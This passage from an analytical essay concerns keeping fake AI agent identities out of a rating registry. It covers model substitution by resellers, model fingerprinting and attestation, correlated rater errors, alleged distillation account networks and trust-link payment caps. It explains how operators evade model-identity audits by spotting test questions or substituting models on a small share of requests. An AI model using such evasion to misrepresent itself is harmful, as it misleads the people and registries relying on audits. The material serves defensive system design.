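A receipt shows which model the provider billed for in past calls. An identity that spent $20 on one model in November can use another in December. It can also spend the $20 on unrelated work and write its ratings with a small free model on its operator's laptop. As Reid and colleagues explain, an agent consists of a model, a *harness* that turns the model's output into actions, and a *scaffold* that provides tools, memory and other services. The operator can replace any of these and keep the same key.

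One model can also run any number of identities. The attacker's 1,000 identities may all send requests to one popular model, but thousands of honest customers may use that model too, so limiting each model to one identity would shut out nearly everyone.

The receipt may name the wrong model, even for past calls. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines *model substitution* as a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertised and billed for. The provider might use a compressed version of the model, substitute only on random requests, or serve the right model when it recognises a test.

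Resellers are a particular concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without disclosing where they send requests. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The study audited 24 endpoints (a model offered at a particular service) from three of these resellers. Eleven failed a model identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

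The low scores show that customers received something worse, but they don't show why. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence, but not proof, of substitution, and note that an endpoint may pass and later behave differently. They chose the three resellers partly for their popularity and do not extend the failure rate to the other 14 resellers.

Substitution can also make one model look like two. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, silently forwarded customers' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. If the allegation is true, an agent with a receipt for Kimi and an agent with a receipt for Claude may have been using the same model. Anthropic makes a similar allegation against another Chinese developer,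 DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with both companies, and although it can see that the requests reached its servers, it had to infer who sent them.

### What fingerprinting and attestation would add

*Model fingerprinting* tries to identify a model from its answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number at random from a list. Different models favour different options, so the auditor asks a trusted source of the advertised model the same questions and compares how often each option comes up.

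Each question gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sources behaved identically. The method converts each *p*-value to tan((½ − *p*)π) and averages the results, so one strong difference can decide the outcome. For example, if one of five equally weighted questions gives *p* = 0.001 and the others give 0.5, the combined *p*-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models in all 240 ordered pairs of advertised model and substitute. They report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests. An audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models in their cost analysis, so auditing 1,000 identities at those prices would cost $3 to $48.

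However, the method tests a model's behaviour, which hidden instructions or different settings can change. Some models failed the test after minor changes to their settings. Such failures would cause more trouble for the registry than for a reseller's customer, because honest operators give their agents different instructions and tools. Even if these differences had no effect, a monthly test at the 5% significance level would wrongly flag 12 or 13 of the 250 honest agents each month. If the errors were independent from month to month, 26% of honest agents would fail at least once in six months.

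An operator can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the model it claims to use. Or it can escape detection by using another model for only a small share of requests. If a tenth of the answers come from another model, the difference in the overall pattern is a tenth of what it would be if every answer did, and detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many requests.

Hardware attestation could tie a new rating to a particular model instead of relying on a bill for past calls. A protected processor would create the agent's key and certify that only a specific program, with specific weights, can sign with it. The certificate would have to cover the harness, which could otherwise discard the model's answer and sign a different one, and the instructions, because an operator can tell a genuine model to favour one service. Providers of closed models would have to offer this themselves,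 and the attacks on attestation keys described earlier would still work.

Xia and colleagues list cryptographic proofs and *fraud proofs* as alternatives to attestation. With a fraud proof, a result stands unless someone demonstrates an error within a set period. Either kind of proof could help to show that a particular model produced an answer, but not who chose its instructions. Different weights also don't establish that models differ in any useful sense. Changing one number among billions changes the hash of the whole file, so an operator could certify 1,000 "different" models that give almost identical answers.

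### Separate control and unshared errors

Two raters can be independent because different operators control them, or because they do not tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote needs both kinds of independence to be reliable.

Suppose five raters each judge a service correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

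If all five are copies that always agree, the chance stays at 70%. The gap grows with the number of raters. A majority of 101 independent raters would be right more than 99.99% of the time, but 101 copies would still be right 70% of the time.

A dishonest operator does more damage because it can choose the wrong answer every time. The table assumes that the remaining honest raters make independent errors.

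| Five raters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest operators with independent errors | 84% |
| Five honest operators whose agents always agree | 70% |
| An attacker controls one rater | 65% |
| An attacker controls two | 34% |
| An attacker controls three | 0% |

Two honest operators that use the same model have separate control but may share errors. One operator that runs five different models may get five usefully different opinions, as long as it has nothing to gain from a false rating. The registry therefore cannot infer independent control from independent errors, or vice versa.

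Partial agreement can also greatly reduce the value of a large group. If every pair of *n* ratings has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With ρ = 0.2, the registry's 250 honest ratings are worth about as much as five independent ones. Adding thousands more with the same correlation would never bring the figure above five.

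The registry can test for shared errors by asking agents to rate services whose quality it already knows. Two raters that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on about 9 of 100 services if their errors were independent, and on about 30 if they always agreed. The registry could then give less weight to groups that tend to be wrong about the same services. An attacker could avoid detection by answering the test questions with different models and coordinating only the ratings it wants to influence, so the test is better at finding honest agents with a common weakness than at finding attackers.

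### More than 20,000 accounts in one network

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large numbers of accounts under common control. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to campaigns by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts made over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them for MiniMax. One proxy network, which resold access to models, managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

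Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on observations by other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and were active in a coordinated pattern. Anthropic expressed high confidence but did not publish the underlying records. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly.

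By September, Anthropic had reported a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second group.

Receipts for 20,000 identities at $20 each would require $400,000 of model use a month. Like the company with the $30,000 compute bill, a proxy network whose customers already bought that much could get the receipts without spending more on compute, as long as it spread the use across its accounts. Some of the networks described in Anthropic's September report also used stolen cards and stolen API keys, so other people paid. Such a network would find a strict credential issuer's limits much harder to meet than the minimum spend.

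The case also shows how hard it can be to identify the operator. Some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, so one network managed the accounts while several organisations decided what to ask. If those customers used the accounts to rate services, treating the whole network as one operator would combine separate raters, but it would be far worse to treat each account as a separate operator.

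### Naming a principal and keeping its record

One way to address these problems is to bind each agent to a named *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. According to *Trust Without Trusting*, a Singapore government framework published in January 2026 requires each agent to carry a verifiable identity and a record of who authorised its actions. The paper comes from MolTrust, a company that runs a registry for such authorisations.

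In its example, a bank authorises a shopping agent to place up to 20 orders an hour, only during the day, for three months. The signed authorisation names the bank and the agent, forbids the agent to delegate its powers, and includes an address where anyone can check whether the bank has revoked it. A verifier refuses any action that the authorisation does not allow.

This works if the issuer has identified the principal correctly and the principal directs the agent. Like the company mandates that GLEIF proposes, the authorisation does not limit how many agents a principal has. If each agent can place 20 orders an hour, a principal with 1,000 agents can place 20,000 an hour unless the bank also limits the total. An attacker can also hide behind several companies it owns. If someone steals a company's key, that company may be blamed for agents it never authorised.

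A registry could also carry an operator's record over to its new identities, so that a banned operator cannot return with a clean history. The registry would need to recognise the operator, for example by a permanent mark from its credential issuer. Anthropic's experience with replacement accounts suggests that a ban achieves little without such a link. But an operator that can form a new company for $100 can still get a clean record if the issuer does not check who controls the company.

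Errors in the other direction harm honest operators. If a company changes hands, its new owners inherit penalties they did not earn. If the registry attaches a proxy network's record to every customer, one dishonest customer can get all the others shut out. A good record can also be misleading, because an agent that earned it with one model may behave differently after its operator switches to another.

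### Detecting common control from patterns

The registry can also search for identities that share a funding source, sign in at the same times or give similar ratings. These checks rely on separate operators leaving mostly unrelated traces. But honest operators who use the same model, agent software and cloud provider may leave similar traces. Their agents may run every hour, send requests from neighbouring addresses and make the same mistakes. An attacker who expects these checks can look less coordinated than the honest group by varying the timing and using several models.

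Comparing every pair of identities also produces many false links. Among 1,000 honest identities there are 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly links 0.1% of pairs would make about 500 false links. If the registry treats every chain of linked identities as one operator, a false link rate of 0.2% would put about 800 of the 1,000 honest identities in one group, assuming the links fall at random.

*Trust Without Trusting* uses the pattern of endorsements to judge whether enough independent organisations have adopted a set of rules. It argues that a simple count is easy to manipulate, and combines five conditions:

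- A minimum time has passed since the thresholds became public.
- Enough organisations have passed a check for false identities.
- They fall into a minimum number of separate clusters.
- No organisation exceeds a set share of the votes.
- No cluster exceeds a set share of the total.

Anyone can repeat the calculation from published data without trusting the party that ran it, but the result does not show that separate clusters have separate controllers. The method assumes that false identities mostly endorse one another and therefore end up in the same cluster. A patient attacker could avoid this by building several groups that never endorse one another. Honest organisations in a small field might also form a single cluster because they work together.

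### How AgentValve limits a whole group

The payment system AgentValve does not need to determine which identities belong together, because its cap on losses applies to a whole group of dishonest agents.

In AgentValve, trust is an amount of money that one agent extends to another. Each amount creates a link with limited capacity, and an agent can pay a provider only through chains of links that can carry the whole payment. If a buyer trusts an intermediary for $10 and the intermediary trusts a translation service for $6, the buyer can pay the service at most $6 through that chain. A $5 payment goes directly to the service but reserves $5 of capacity on both links, so nobody else can use that capacity at the same time.

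Positive feedback from the buyer releases the reserved capacity and creates a direct $5 link from the buyer to the service. Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, only releases the capacity. Negative feedback permanently removes $5 from each link in the chain.

Any chain from an honest agent to the attacker's group has to cross a link from an honest agent into that group. If *C* is the total capacity of those links, the amount *F* that honest agents can lose at any one time satisfies

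*F* ≤ *C*.

If two honest agents each trust the attacker for $10, *C* is $20. The attacker can create 1,000 more identities that trust one another for millions of dollars, but *C* remains $20.

The initial trust comes from *TrustRoots*, agents that the designers assume are honest. Somebody has to choose these agents in advance, much as the registry chooses its issuers. The roots also introduce newcomers, and the proof counts the trust they extend as honest. If an attacker controlled a root, the guarantee would no longer cover honest newcomers who relied on that root.

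Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two simpler policies, one that counted positive reviews and one that added up the value of the transactions behind them. With 10,000 false identities behind links of fixed total capacity *C*, the possible loss reached 10,000 times *C* under the simpler policies and stayed at *C* under AgentValve. The test confirms that the software enforces the limit, but because *C* was fixed, it does not measure how much trust a persuasive attacker could gain.

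A network with few trust links also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of them by any route. The system admitted 13 payments when it allowed one chain of at most two links, and 50 when it allowed eight chains of up to ten links each. In a denser artificial network with 8,192 participants, the system admitted every payment under the looser limits.

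Longer chains also let an attacker act as a buyer and leave false negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. The attacker first has to gain trust by paying honest agents, and each dollar it pays can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a chain. With *H* = 10, the maximum is $9. The attacker's real cost may be lower than the amount it pays, because it may receive useful services or refunds in return.

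To receive its first link from a TrustRoot, a new provider pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so it must give up $100 before it can accept a $100 order from a stranger. It also pays transaction fees of about 6 to 28 cents, at the prices in the study, to register and open the link. New buyers pay no such entry fee, but their first purchase must fit within the capacity that a root has extended to the provider.

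The fee prevents an attacker from gaining extra initial trust by splitting into more identities, because ten $10 links cost as much as one $100 link. But trust can grow afterwards. An attacker could pay $100 to join, serve ten new customers honestly for $100 each, and receive a $100 link from each. It could then cheat honest agents of up to $1,100 at once. Positive feedback from its own false identities would not help, because such feedback creates links only within the attacker's group.

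The limit also applies at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system releases the reserved capacity and the attacker can use it again.

AgentValve controls payments, but Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier system, SumUp, used trust links to limit votes. If the links could carry the votes of all 250 honest agents but only 20 votes from the attacker's group, the attacker's 1,000 identities would supply 20 of 270 ratings, or 7%, instead of 80%. A thousand honest newcomers who joined through the same links as the attacker would also have only 20 votes among them until other agents began to trust them.
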